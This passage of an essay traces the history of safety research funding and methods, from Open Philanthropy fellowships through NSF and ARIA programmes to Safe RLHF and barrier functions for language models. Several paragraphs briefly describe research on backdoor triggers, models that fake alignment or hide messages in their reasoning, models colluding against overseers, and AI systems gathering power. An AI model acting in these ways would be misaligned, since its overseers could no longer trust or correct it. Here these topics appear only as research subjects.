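Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students provides a second measure, because fellows chose their own topics. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) gives them "a broad mandate" to work out which research is most valuable. The table sorts fellows by the main subject in the biography published with each award, though some could go in more than one row.

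| Research topic | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, robotics and systems that react to the learner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness and reliability | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Human preferences and alignment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Language and interpretability | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Other machine learning | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
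| All fellows | 7 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 41 |
| Approximate cost, $ million | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 8.7 |

Open Philanthropy reports four fellows for 2021 but lists five, and the table includes all five. The two fellows in the first row are Felix Berkenkamp and Max Simchowitz, a Berkeley student who studied learning in environments that respond to the learner's measurements.

Two fellows are too few to show a decline in control research. If the two had been placed at random among the 41 fellows, both would have been in the first two classes about 13 per cent of the time. The fellowship never supported much control research.

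The rise in alignment is harder to explain by chance, which would put six or more of the nine alignment fellows in the 2022 class only about once in 170 draws. That figure exaggerates the evidence somewhat, because the biographies are open to interpretation and this row stood out only after looking at the data. The selection of fellows had also changed. Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of the 2022 fellows with the Future of Life Institute, and four of those five are in the alignment row.

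Biographies from different years may also describe the same interests differently. Cynthia Chen, in the 2022 class, was also a student of Andreas Krause, who had supervised Berkenkamp at ETH Zurich. Berkenkamp's stated interest was robots that learn safely within physical limits, while Chen's was AI that follows human preferences when mistakes have serious consequences and people give little feedback. These are different problems, though both involve learning when errors are serious.

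### Which research reduces extinction risk?

Researchers who worried about extinction disagreed about which work would help. Andrew Critch, who worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley, scored ten areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), using a scale he called "entirely subjective". He had spent two years on a longer report about the same question with David Krueger, who later received money under the 2021 request.

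| Area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 3/10 |
| Learning human preferences | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Reinforcement learning with many agents | 2/10 | 4/10 |
| Foundations of agency | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 4/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 3/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7/10 | 5/10 |
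| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 |

Critch argues against robustness research on economic grounds. Companies can't sell unreliable products, so they will pay for robustness anyway, and faster progress mostly brings the launch forward. For example, a firm might plan to release a driverless car once it crashes less than once in a million miles. Better robustness research might move the release from 2030 to 2028, but the car would crash just as often at launch, and society would have two fewer years to prepare.

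Christiano objected in the comments that companies weigh several qualities at once. If the firm cares about speed and cost as well as crashes, cheaper reliability will lead it to release a more reliable car. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data. The answer probably varies by industry. Aviation has something like a fixed threshold, while companies have released chatbots with well-known faults.

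They also disagreed about where the danger lies. Christiano argued that much of it comes from AI systems trying to do things nobody wants, so giving developers better control over what systems try to do reduces the risk directly. Critch thought catastrophe was more likely to come from many systems interacting, even if each did what its owner wanted. Critch therefore scored preference learning, the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as low as robustness, and expected it to help companies sell products and advertisements sooner. The forecast about products looks right, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 after training it in much the same way as InstructGPT, but that doesn't show that the method made catastrophe more likely.

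The essay also contains a good argument for robustness. If society hands a task to an AI system a million times, and any one failure would be a catastrophe, people need to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each handover to be even 55 per cent sure of avoiding catastrophe. Critch asked how anyone could know this from a thousand successful trials if conditions keep changing, and called this a robustness question. Christiano pointed out that robustness research basically aims to answer it, and that Critch had said little about why such research would not make progress.

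Critch's table has no row for control theory, safe exploration or formal verification, but it does favour one area of robotics, human-robot interaction. Critch wanted most AI researchers to move into that field because it makes them think about real people, and because robots, like the future economy, have too many possible states for anyone to keep in mind. His recommended papers include work by Dragan, Fisac and Sastry. A year later, Open Philanthropy shared his interest in interpretability, but its request omitted human-robot interaction and included human feedback as one of its four directions.

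Hendrycks and colleagues took a different view of robustness, treating it as one of four parts of the field, alongside monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (for example, using machine learning to defend computers against attack). They argued that a safe system needs all four because each catches failures that the others miss. They cited the 2015 research priorities and *Concrete Problems*, which two of them, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had co-written.

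Hendrycks and colleagues' best argument for robustness concerns the reward model. Training a language model is a search for answers that score highly, much like an attacker's search for pixels that fool an image classifier. The confident nonsense that scored 12 is in effect an adversarial example. If so, research that began with image classifiers also bears on whether a machine can safely pursue a learned objective. They nonetheless wanted researchers to spend less effort on tiny changes to images and more on large or unforeseen attacks, and they mention certification only briefly.

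Safe exploration, one of the five concrete problems in 2016, no longer has its own heading in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. They cite the Safety Gym paper in a sentence on teaching systems to obey constraints and act cautiously. The sentence comes under unintended consequences, a problem they rate as highly neglected but hard to make progress on.

In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author defended much of the same list as a way to reduce the risk of human extinction. They explained that much of the 2021 paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. After 2015, Open Philanthropy had worried about researchers relabelling ordinary research as safety research, but here researchers who cared about extinction were presenting their agenda as ordinary machine learning.

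The post gives adversarial robustness the highest of three ratings for importance and the lowest for neglectedness. It argues that robustness methods for images don't make systems more capable in general, and often make them less accurate. Critch's complaint could still hold, because it was that reliable systems reach the market sooner, which could happen without any gain in accuracy. The post also lists objections to its own position, including that methods developed for images had transferred poorly to text.

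It also briefly defends proofs, arguing that researchers can sometimes guarantee a network's behaviour from its weights, so they need not deploy it without knowing how it will behave. It calls this "certified behavior" more neglected and tractable than related work on the goals that networks acquire in training.

No one in this debate championed safe exploration to a similar degree. The closest idea was that AI systems should prefer reversible actions, which Moldovan and Abbeel had turned into a mathematical condition in 2012. Hendrycks and his co-author doubted the available methods because an agent that keeps its options open may also gather power. For example, an AI system might acquire money and computers to make sure it can always change course, whereas a rover that always makes sure it can get home is harmless.

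### The $40 million request of 2025

In 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a broad request for technical safety research that was almost entirely about language models. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) planned to spend about $40 million over five months, more than twice the total from the 2021 request, on grants of between $50,000 and $5 million. It lists 21 research areas in five groups:

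| Group | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | Inputs that make a model misbehave, hidden triggers, removing dangerous knowledge |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | Models that pretend to be aligned, hidden messages in written reasoning |
| Model transparency | 7 | Monitoring a network's internal activity, benchmarks for interpretability |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour, theory of how networks generalise |
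| Other approaches | 2 | Clearer thinking about risks, new plans for superintelligence |

Three areas in the first group grew fairly directly out of research on robustness and security. The first is the search for inputs that make a language model pursue goals its developers tried to prevent, an updated form of the adversarial example. The second is the search for alternatives to adversarial training (training networks on attacks), because it had failed to produce reliable language models. The third is planting hidden triggers in models and testing whether safety training removes them. Open Philanthropy marked all three as favourites.

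In the method for the whole group, one team tries to make a model obey a specification with very high reliability, and another searches for cases that violate it. DeepMind's verification team had proposed the same cycle in 2019, but with a further step that the 2025 request leaves out, a proof that no violations remained.

Estimating rare misbehaviour, also a favourite, is the item on the list closest to formal verification. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a billion conversations. A million random tests would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, yet it would happen about once a day in a service with a billion conversations a day. The request is for methods that use the structure of the network's internal activity to estimate the probability of such behaviour, even when it is too small to measure by sampling. An estimate is weaker than a proof that no such conversation exists,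 but may be possible for networks that no verifier can handle.

The list also includes "control evaluations", which test whether safeguards can contain AI models that may be working together against their overseers. Here "control" means overseeing untrusted software. None of the 21 areas concerns controlling a physical machine, such as a robot, a vehicle or a power plant. Open Philanthropy mentions nuclear power plants and orbital rockets only as examples of technology that people trust because engineers have sound theories of how it works. It expected to fund some research outside the 21 areas, but said it would prioritize applications within them.

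## 2023 to 2026: new public programmes for safety guarantees

Open Philanthropy's own requests for proposals had little room for control engineers after 2021, but some of its money reached them through the US government. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $20 million to spend over two years. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million to distribute to researchers through the programme. A learning-enabled system is any machine or service with a part that learned its behaviour from data, such as a car that uses a neural network to interpret its camera images.

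### What applicants had to promise

Much of NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, would be familiar to a control engineer. Applicants had to describe an end-to-end safety guarantee in plain English, list the assumptions about the environment it depends on, and provide a way to check how far the system meets the guarantee. Russell and colleagues had stated the same idea as a theorem in 2015, with φ for the assumptions and ψ for the guarantee.

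The "end-to-end" requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose a network estimates the gap to a wall from camera images and is never wrong by more than 5 m. Proving this error bound doesn't rule out a crash, and a proof about the braking controller assumes that the gap is known. Together, the two proofs give a guarantee for the whole car. If the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², the car is safe as long as it brakes fully once the measured gap falls to v²/10 + 5, which is 45 m at 20 m/s. The list of assumptions must then include the 5 m error bound, the 5 m/s² braking, and the weather and lighting in which the error bound holds.

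Other parts of the call resemble the AI safety literature. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, which is very close to the "competent misgeneralization" in Open Philanthropy's 2021 request. NSF also wanted methods for reverse-engineering learned models to find behaviour that tests miss, which AI safety researchers call interpretability. The call began by requiring that systems withstand extreme events and that developers monitor them for anomalies. These requirements match two of the four parts into which Hendrycks and colleagues had divided the field. Open Philanthropy, or researchers close to it, probably influenced the wording.

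NSF took a middle position on proof. It warned that guarantees covering every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible" for learned components, but accepted evidence from test data if the test conditions were realistic and suitably pessimistic. For example, 3,000 simulated approaches to the wall on wet roads with worn brakes, all without a crash, give about 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate under those conditions is below one in 1,000. This is a weaker guarantee than a robust safe set, but it doesn't require proving anything about the network.

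The exclusions also helped to define the field. NSF refused proposals that would make systems safer mainly as a by-product of better accuracy on standard tasks, which ruled out a common way of relabelling ordinary machine learning as safety research. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, including much of the work on adversarial examples, although security was one of the four headings in the 2015 research priorities. NSF gave no reason for this second exclusion, but it already funded computer security through a separate programme.

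### The first 11 awards

NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million in 2023, an average of about $1 million each. Sorted by main subject, they are:

| Field | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Control and safety filters | 4 | Princeton; Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
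| Verifying or stress-testing autonomous vehicles and robots | 2 | Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin |

The first three rows contain eight of the 11 projects. One of the 24 named recipients from Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals was a roboticist. Princeton, where Fisac works, won an award for a vision-based safety filter. The Illinois and South Carolina project is called "Data-enabled Simplex", after an older design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complicated, unverified one.

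None of the 11 summaries mentions reverse-engineering a network. NSF's single call covered the interests of both communities, but control engineers and roboticists won most of the money in the first round.

### Designing, deploying and designing again

Mallon (2023) reports in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, of the University of Pennsylvania, use "end-to-end" to mean the whole process of designing and deploying a machine, whereas others use it to mean all of the machine's components.

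During design, engineers train the machine for "known unknowns", the problems they can predict, either by varying the training environments at random or by training for the worst conditions they expect. In use, the machine also meets "unknown unknowns". It then has to detect that its surroundings lie outside its training, and to balance staying safe against learning more. The engineers use the new data in the next round of design.

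Suppose the designers of a four-legged robot expect floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.4. Walking at 1 m/s, the robot should be able to stop within 13 cm, but on a patch of oil with a coefficient of 0.1, it would slide 51 cm. A single slip would reveal a danger that a day of walking on dry concrete would not. Matni calls measurements like the slip "safety rich data" and wants a theory for calculating how much more valuable they are than ordinary ones. The two researchers planned to test their methods on a walking robot in a search-and-rescue exercise with unpredictable ground and weather.

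Feeding data from operation back into design isn't new, since Gillula and Tomlin's quadrotor used flight data to correct a disturbance bound in 2012. A theory of which data to collect would be new. The project also allows accidents that earlier researchers tried to rule out. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni told Mallon, as long as the robot eventually succeeds in its environment. That is reasonable for laboratory robots but not for power stations. Matni also expects repeated rounds to eventually capture even the unknown unknowns, which can happen only if the environment stops producing new ones.

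### Constraints on a sequence of words

The project at UCLA and Illinois is about programs that generate a sequence piece by piece, as a language model does with words. In its two-sentence summary, NSF promises algorithms that assess the safety of such programs in various scenarios and give assurance about their behaviour in critical uses. NSF doesn't name a method there, but the project's title, "Verifying and Enforcing Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation", distinguishes verifying safety constraints from enforcing them.

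As with the braking car, a word can be harmless when the model chooses it but leave hardly any acceptable way to finish the sentence. Suppose a model starts its answer with opening A 60 per cent of the time and opening B 40 per cent. If 90 per cent of its continuations after A break some rule, compared with 10 per cent after B, then without intervention the model breaks the rule in 54 + 4 = 58 per cent of its answers. Verification means calculating that figure, or at least bounding it.

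The crudest way to enforce the rule is to let the model choose its opening as usual and block the forbidden continuations. The model would still choose A 60 per cent of the time, and would then have to finish in a way it normally chooses once in ten. A program that looks ahead does better. Acceptable answers make up 42 per cent of the model's output, 6 per cent starting with A and 36 per cent with B, so the program should choose A one time in seven to keep the answers as natural as possible. A real model has tens of thousands of possible next words at each step, so no program can list every continuation, and the research problem is to find good estimates of these percentages or bounds on them.

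All of this assumes a rule that a computer can check, such as "never print a customer's phone number". NSF also expects the project to reduce discrimination and align AI systems with human values, which are much harder goals to write as constraints on text.

### The second round and the archive

NSF closed its second round in January 2024. CPS-VO, a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, lists a programme award that isn't among the first 11. It funds work on combining learning methods that use a model of the system with methods that don't, so at least some of the later money also went to familiar questions in control and reinforcement learning. Neither NSF nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published a review of the results like the one that followed the 2015 grants.

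NSF now marks the call as archived without explaining why, but the reason is probably routine. NSF planned only two rounds from the start. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a copy of the federal notice, lists 16 January 2024 as the closing date and 15 February 2024 as the archive date. Archiving a call doesn't end its grants, the largest of which can run for four years.

### World model, specification, verifier

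In May 2024, David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as "davidad", and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. His co-authors came from several groups that had once worked separately. Russell and Tegmark had written the 2015 research priorities, Christian Szegedy had described adversarial examples, Clark Barrett had co-written Reluplex, and Alessandro Abate of Oxford worked on the control and verification of systems that behave partly at random.

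They build a guarantee from three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The guarantee can be a probability. In one simple form, it is

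P( the system breaks the specification, according to world model W ) ≤ ε

For example, a car might travel at 20 m/s and start to brake 40 m from a wall. In the world model, the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² on 999 approaches in 1,000, and only 2 m/s² on the other one, when the road is icy. The specification allows one crash in 500 approaches. Under this model, the car stops within 40 m except on ice, where it needs 100 m. It therefore crashes on at most one approach in 1,000, and the verifier can prove that it meets the specification. But if the road is actually icy on one approach in 50, the car crashes ten times as often as the specification allows, even though the proof is correct for the world model.

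One remedy is to require the bound to hold for a set of world models, such as every frequency of ice from one in 1,000 to one in 50. The car then has to start braking at 100 m or drive more slowly, as it would under a robust controller. The proof now covers what happens in the world as a result of a network's answer, whereas certified robustness covers only the answer itself.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

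By then Dalrymple was also directing Safeguarded AI, a programme built on this plan at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government had set up to fund risky research. Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million, several times that of the NSF programme, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

Its first aim was to build a "gatekeeper". Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice of the first call, describes this as an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In effect, a gatekeeper is a safety filter with a much larger world model and a proof for what it lets through. ARIA hoped that working examples would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

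ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to build the gatekeeper, and applications. It planned to give a single non-profit organisation £18 million for the machine learning. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, listed possible applications, such as energy systems, epidemics, aircraft and spacecraft dynamics, and robots that work among people. Control engineers had worked on several of these for decades.

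Most of the 22 theory projects that ARIA funded are by mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. About nine of the titles listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page refer to category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures fit together, or to its diagrams. ARIA wanted to use category theory as a common language for joining different kinds of models, such as differential equations for a turbine and a flow chart for its software. About six projects are closer to verification, including Abate's work on certifying AI agents, Radu Calinescu's at York on random systems, and Mirco Giacobbe's at Birmingham on "supermartingale certificates". Vanessa Kosoy, who came from the older safety group around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also received a grant.

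A supermartingale certificate extends Lyapunov's idea to random motion. It is a function V of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every state where the system has failed, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If such a function exists, the probability that the system ever fails is at most the value of V at the starting state.

Suppose a robot on a cliff path moves one pace away from the edge with probability 0.8 at each step and slips one pace towards it with probability 0.2. Let V = (1/4)ᵏ, where k is its distance from the edge in paces. At the edge, V is 1. After one step, the average value of V is

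0.8 · (1/4)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.2 · (1/4)ᵏ⁻¹ = (0.2 + 0.8) · (1/4)ᵏ = (1/4)ᵏ

This equals the old value, so V is a valid certificate. A robot that starts three paces from the edge has at most a 1 in 64 chance of ever falling, however long it walks. Checking the formula took one line, but finding it is harder. For complicated systems, researchers now train neural networks to do this.

In 2021, a control journal published Abate and Giacobbe's method for training neural networks as Lyapunov functions. ARIA was therefore paying them to continue work they had started before the programme existed.

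### From cyber-physical systems to cybersecurity

ARIA changed the programme several times in under a year. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed and put the £18 million into the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought the skills that a dedicated team would have developed were now likely to arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have chosen no team.

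ARIA had funded a first phase of projects to prepare for applications. University of Oxford (2025) describes one that uses PRISM, an established tool for verifying systems with random behaviour, to check AI in business processes. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA then cancelled the second phase, in which teams would have built AI systems for such uses, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes this to the speed of AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from open release. With open release, people can get the same capabilities without a gatekeeper, so the gatekeeper reduces risk much less.

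Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break.

ARIA argues in its cybersecurity call that an attacker needs only one working chain of flaws, so a defender has to secure every entry point. Proofs suit this problem well because they cover every input. ARIA offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for work in eight-week sprints, with a separate team trying to break the results. By December 2026 it had chosen eight projects for a total of £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

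NSF had excluded security against adversaries from its programme on safe systems three years earlier, but ARIA made it the first application. ARIA also came to use the safety label less. In 2025 its *Safeguarded AI* page gave the goal as "a new era for AI safety", and the programme belonged to a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI". By late 2026 the area was called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", and the stated goal was to model and verify critical systems with fleets of AI agents. Much of the mathematical work continued. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed Abate's, Calinescu's and Giacobbe's projects as active, though it listed Kosoy's and several others as closed.

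### Who can write the world model?

The world model and the specification each fit on one line for a car and a wall, but nobody knows how to write either for a general-purpose assistant. If someone asks a chatbot how to grow a bacterium, whether the answer does harm depends on who is asking, what they already know, what equipment they have and what they do next. The world model would have to cover microbiology and human intentions, and the specification would have to distinguish helping to make a weapon from teaching biology. If either is wrong, the proof does not show that the assistant is safe in the real world. As Russell and colleagues had pointed out, no further proof can check the specification.

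The simplest reply is to narrow the task. A program that only schedules power stations needs a model of the electricity grid, which engineers largely have, and it produces a timetable that a gatekeeper can check. This is a good reply for grids, but it requires developers to accept the restriction, and so far they have preferred to release systems that attempt almost any task.

Ammann also suggests writing specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which avoids having to define a good outcome. For example, a specification might allow a grid controller to raise the chance of a blackout by at most 0.1 percentage points. But doing nothing is sometimes the wrong baseline. If a car is 40 m from a wall and approaching it at 20 m/s, doing nothing means crashing, so the fair comparison is with a backup controller that brakes.

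AI may help people write the specification. ARIA is paying for tools that help people work out what they want and then show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in what they have specified. While the system runs, a monitor would compare what it observes with the world model, as Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor did when the researchers switched on a fan. A monitor could detect weak brakes after a few gentle stops, but not a hazard whose first sign is a crash. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and to whom, and ARIA has funded economists, lawyers and political scientists to work on this.

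These replies are fairly convincing for aircraft and power grids, where engineers already write models and regulators set limits on failure. They help little with an assistant that talks to anyone about anything. ARIA attributes its move to cybersecurity to the pace of AI, not to any trouble with world models. The move does, however, avoid the worst of the modelling problem, because a processor is far easier to model than a person.

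### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the labour of proving software correct was as great an obstacle as specifying what it should do. In the 2010s, DARPA's HACMS programme showed that verified software could withstand skilled attackers, even on a crewed helicopter. But the effort of proof rose steeply with the size of the system, so few others could spare the labour.

The effort needed to produce machine-checked proofs fell sharply in 2026. That September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians had been working towards a machine-checked version for years. Anthropic's model Claude wrote one in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13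 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

Such a proof can be trusted regardless of its author's honesty or understanding, because a small program called the checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. Dalrymple argued in 2025 that this also makes proofs a good training task for AI. A model can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases they contain, but a proof has to hold for every case.

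Somebody still has to read the statement of the theorem, though not the 13 million lines. Even a short statement can contain a mistake. Whole numbers in Lean usually start at zero, so a version that omitted the word "positive" would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. People would notice that mistake because no proof could pass the checker. A mistake that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If someone wrote that n lies strictly between 2 and 3, the theorem would be true only because there is no such whole number, and the checker would accept a proof a few lines long.

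Software specifications can have the same weakness. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, and an AI system could easily prove that it does. A correct specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in November, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, at about a seventh of the original length and with no researcher directing them. The speed is hard to compare with the first run because Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the definitions behind those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The agents organised themselves and found the proofs,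 but the definitions they were given had already fixed what the theorem meant.

Software verification is more directly relevant to safety. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) averages about 1.5 million lines per library. Human experts could not have written that much at any realistic price, so Claude makes verification feasible at a larger scale as well as cheaper.

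The libraries may still have bugs, because each proof covers only the properties that someone stated. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer asked a model to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but argue that it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe this. But Ammann makes the same point about ARIA's own tools, and Keles (2026), who is optimistic about the field, warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

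Control theory should benefit too, because Lyapunov functions and the invariants in Platzer's proofs are hard to find but comparatively easy to check, which suits an AI system with a trusted checker. However, verifiers in 2026 still can't handle large neural networks, and engineers still have to measure a car's actual braking performance.

ARIA has not ruled out a return to physical machines. Ammann leaves open another call for applications in 2027, and the long list of possible subjects includes industrial process control, medical devices and robots that operate around people.

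## 2023 to 2026: control methods applied to language models

While the NSF and ARIA funded work on new kinds of guarantee, other researchers, some from safe reinforcement learning and others from control engineering, tried existing control methods on language models. They first had to decide what counts as a state, an action, a disturbance and a failure in text generation.

### From a car to a chatbot

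| | Car and wall | Chatbot | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Gap and speed | The prompt and the text so far | Shopping cart, bank balance, web page, time left |
| Action | Brake or accelerate | Add a word | Write a command, such as a click |
| Disturbance | Wet road, worn brakes | Chance in the choice of words, the user's next message | Price changes, website faults |
| Failure set | Gap below zero | Texts that people judge harmful | Bank balance below the month's living costs |

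In some ways a chatbot is easier to control than a car. Engineers know only roughly how a car will respond to its brakes, but they know exactly how adding a word changes a text. A chatbot can also stop at any word and refuse to continue, and its operator can delete a bad draft before anyone reads it. If a refusal always counts as safe, almost every unfinished answer is in the safe set, because the chatbot can still end it with a refusal.

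The failure set is much harder to define for text than for a robot avoiding a wall, where the margin to failure is a measurable distance. Nobody can write a formula for harmful text, so researchers train a network to score it and treat the score as the margin. Harm can also build up over a conversation. For example, a user might ask for a dangerous recipe through five questions whose answers each look harmless on their own.

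An agent that uses tools raises two problems that also arise in controlling a car. Some actions, such as making a payment, can't be undone the way a draft can be deleted, and refusing to act may itself cause harm. But some of the agent's failures are easy to define because they involve measurable quantities, such as a bank balance.

### Safe RLHF

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one reward model scores each answer, so a single number covers both helpfulness and harm. These often conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harm and treated harm as a constraint.

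Seventy crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Two networks learn from this data. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, as in ordinary RLHF. The cost model learns which of two answers is more harmful, and also whether each one is harmful at all. It gives each answer a cost C, where

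probability that the answer is harmful = 1 / (1 + e^−C)

A cost of 2 therefore means an 88 per cent chance of harm, and a cost of −2 means 12 per cent. The safety labels set zero as the fixed threshold that a constraint requires, because a ranking shows only that one answer is worse than another.

Dai and colleagues would have liked to require C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead:

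maximise over π: E[ R ]

subject to: E[ C ] ≤ L

R is the reward model's score and L is the limit. They trained the model in three rounds, with L at 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. This is a constrained Markov decision process, and they solved it with the Lagrangian method, in which the program raises a fine on cost until the policy meets the limit. The language model learns to maximise

( R − λC ) / (1 + λ)

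where λ is the fine. At λ = 1, reward and cost count equally. At λ = 3, cost has three quarters of the weight. During training, the program keeps updating the fine:

ln λ(next) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − L)

The third round started with λ = 1 and α = 0.04. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the limit of −3 by 2, so ln λ rises from 0 to 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If the average cost is −5, λ falls to 0.92. In Safety Gym's version of the method λ could fall to zero, but here it stays positive because the update multiplies λ instead of adding to it.

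The experiments began with Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often gave harmful answers. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training set. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's answers to the team's own test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Elo ratings based on human judgements imply that the judges would prefer the final model's answer to Alpaca's about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

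Alpaca was easy to improve on, and the new prompts probably account for part of the improvement. A comparison with fixed penalties is better evidence for the constraint itself. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high values improved one quality but worsened the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the changing penalty when GPT-4 judged the results. Achiam and colleagues had found much the same with simulated robots in 2017.

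The constraint still applies only to an average. If 90 per cent of answers have a cost of −4 and 10 per cent have a cost of 6, the average is exactly −3, so a model can meet the limit while one answer in ten is almost certainly harmful. The method does not guarantee the measured figure of 2.45 per cent. It also covers only single questions and answers, so it would not catch the recipe requested in five parts.

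### From simulated robots to chatbots

Safe RLHF comes directly from safe reinforcement learning. Five of the eight people who wrote it, Dai, Xuehai Pan, Ruiyang Sun, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, also worked on *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, which was released the same month as Safe RLHF. Three months earlier, in the dataset paper *BeaverTails* (2023), the same group had trained Alpaca-7B with PPO-Lagrangian, one of the five algorithms OpenAI compared in 2019.

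Others have since changed most parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update rule to models that also take images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing penalty with a fixed one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the trained model. The same paper describes a 2025 method, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. This raises the safety guarantee from the lowest level to the middle one in the ranking by Brunke and colleagues.

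### Barrier functions for text

Safe RLHF changes a model during training, while a control barrier function can filter the output of a model that is already trained. In *CBF-LLM* (2024), Miyaoka and Inoue, two engineers at Keio University in Japan, built such a filter with Llama 3 and a smaller language model, RoBERTa.

Let b be the safety score of the text so far, with zero at the edge of the safe set and positive values inside it. *BarrierSteer* (2026) gives the general condition, which is that b may not fall faster than some increasing function of b itself. For a program that adds one word at a time, a simple version is

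b(next) ≥ (1 − α) · b(now)

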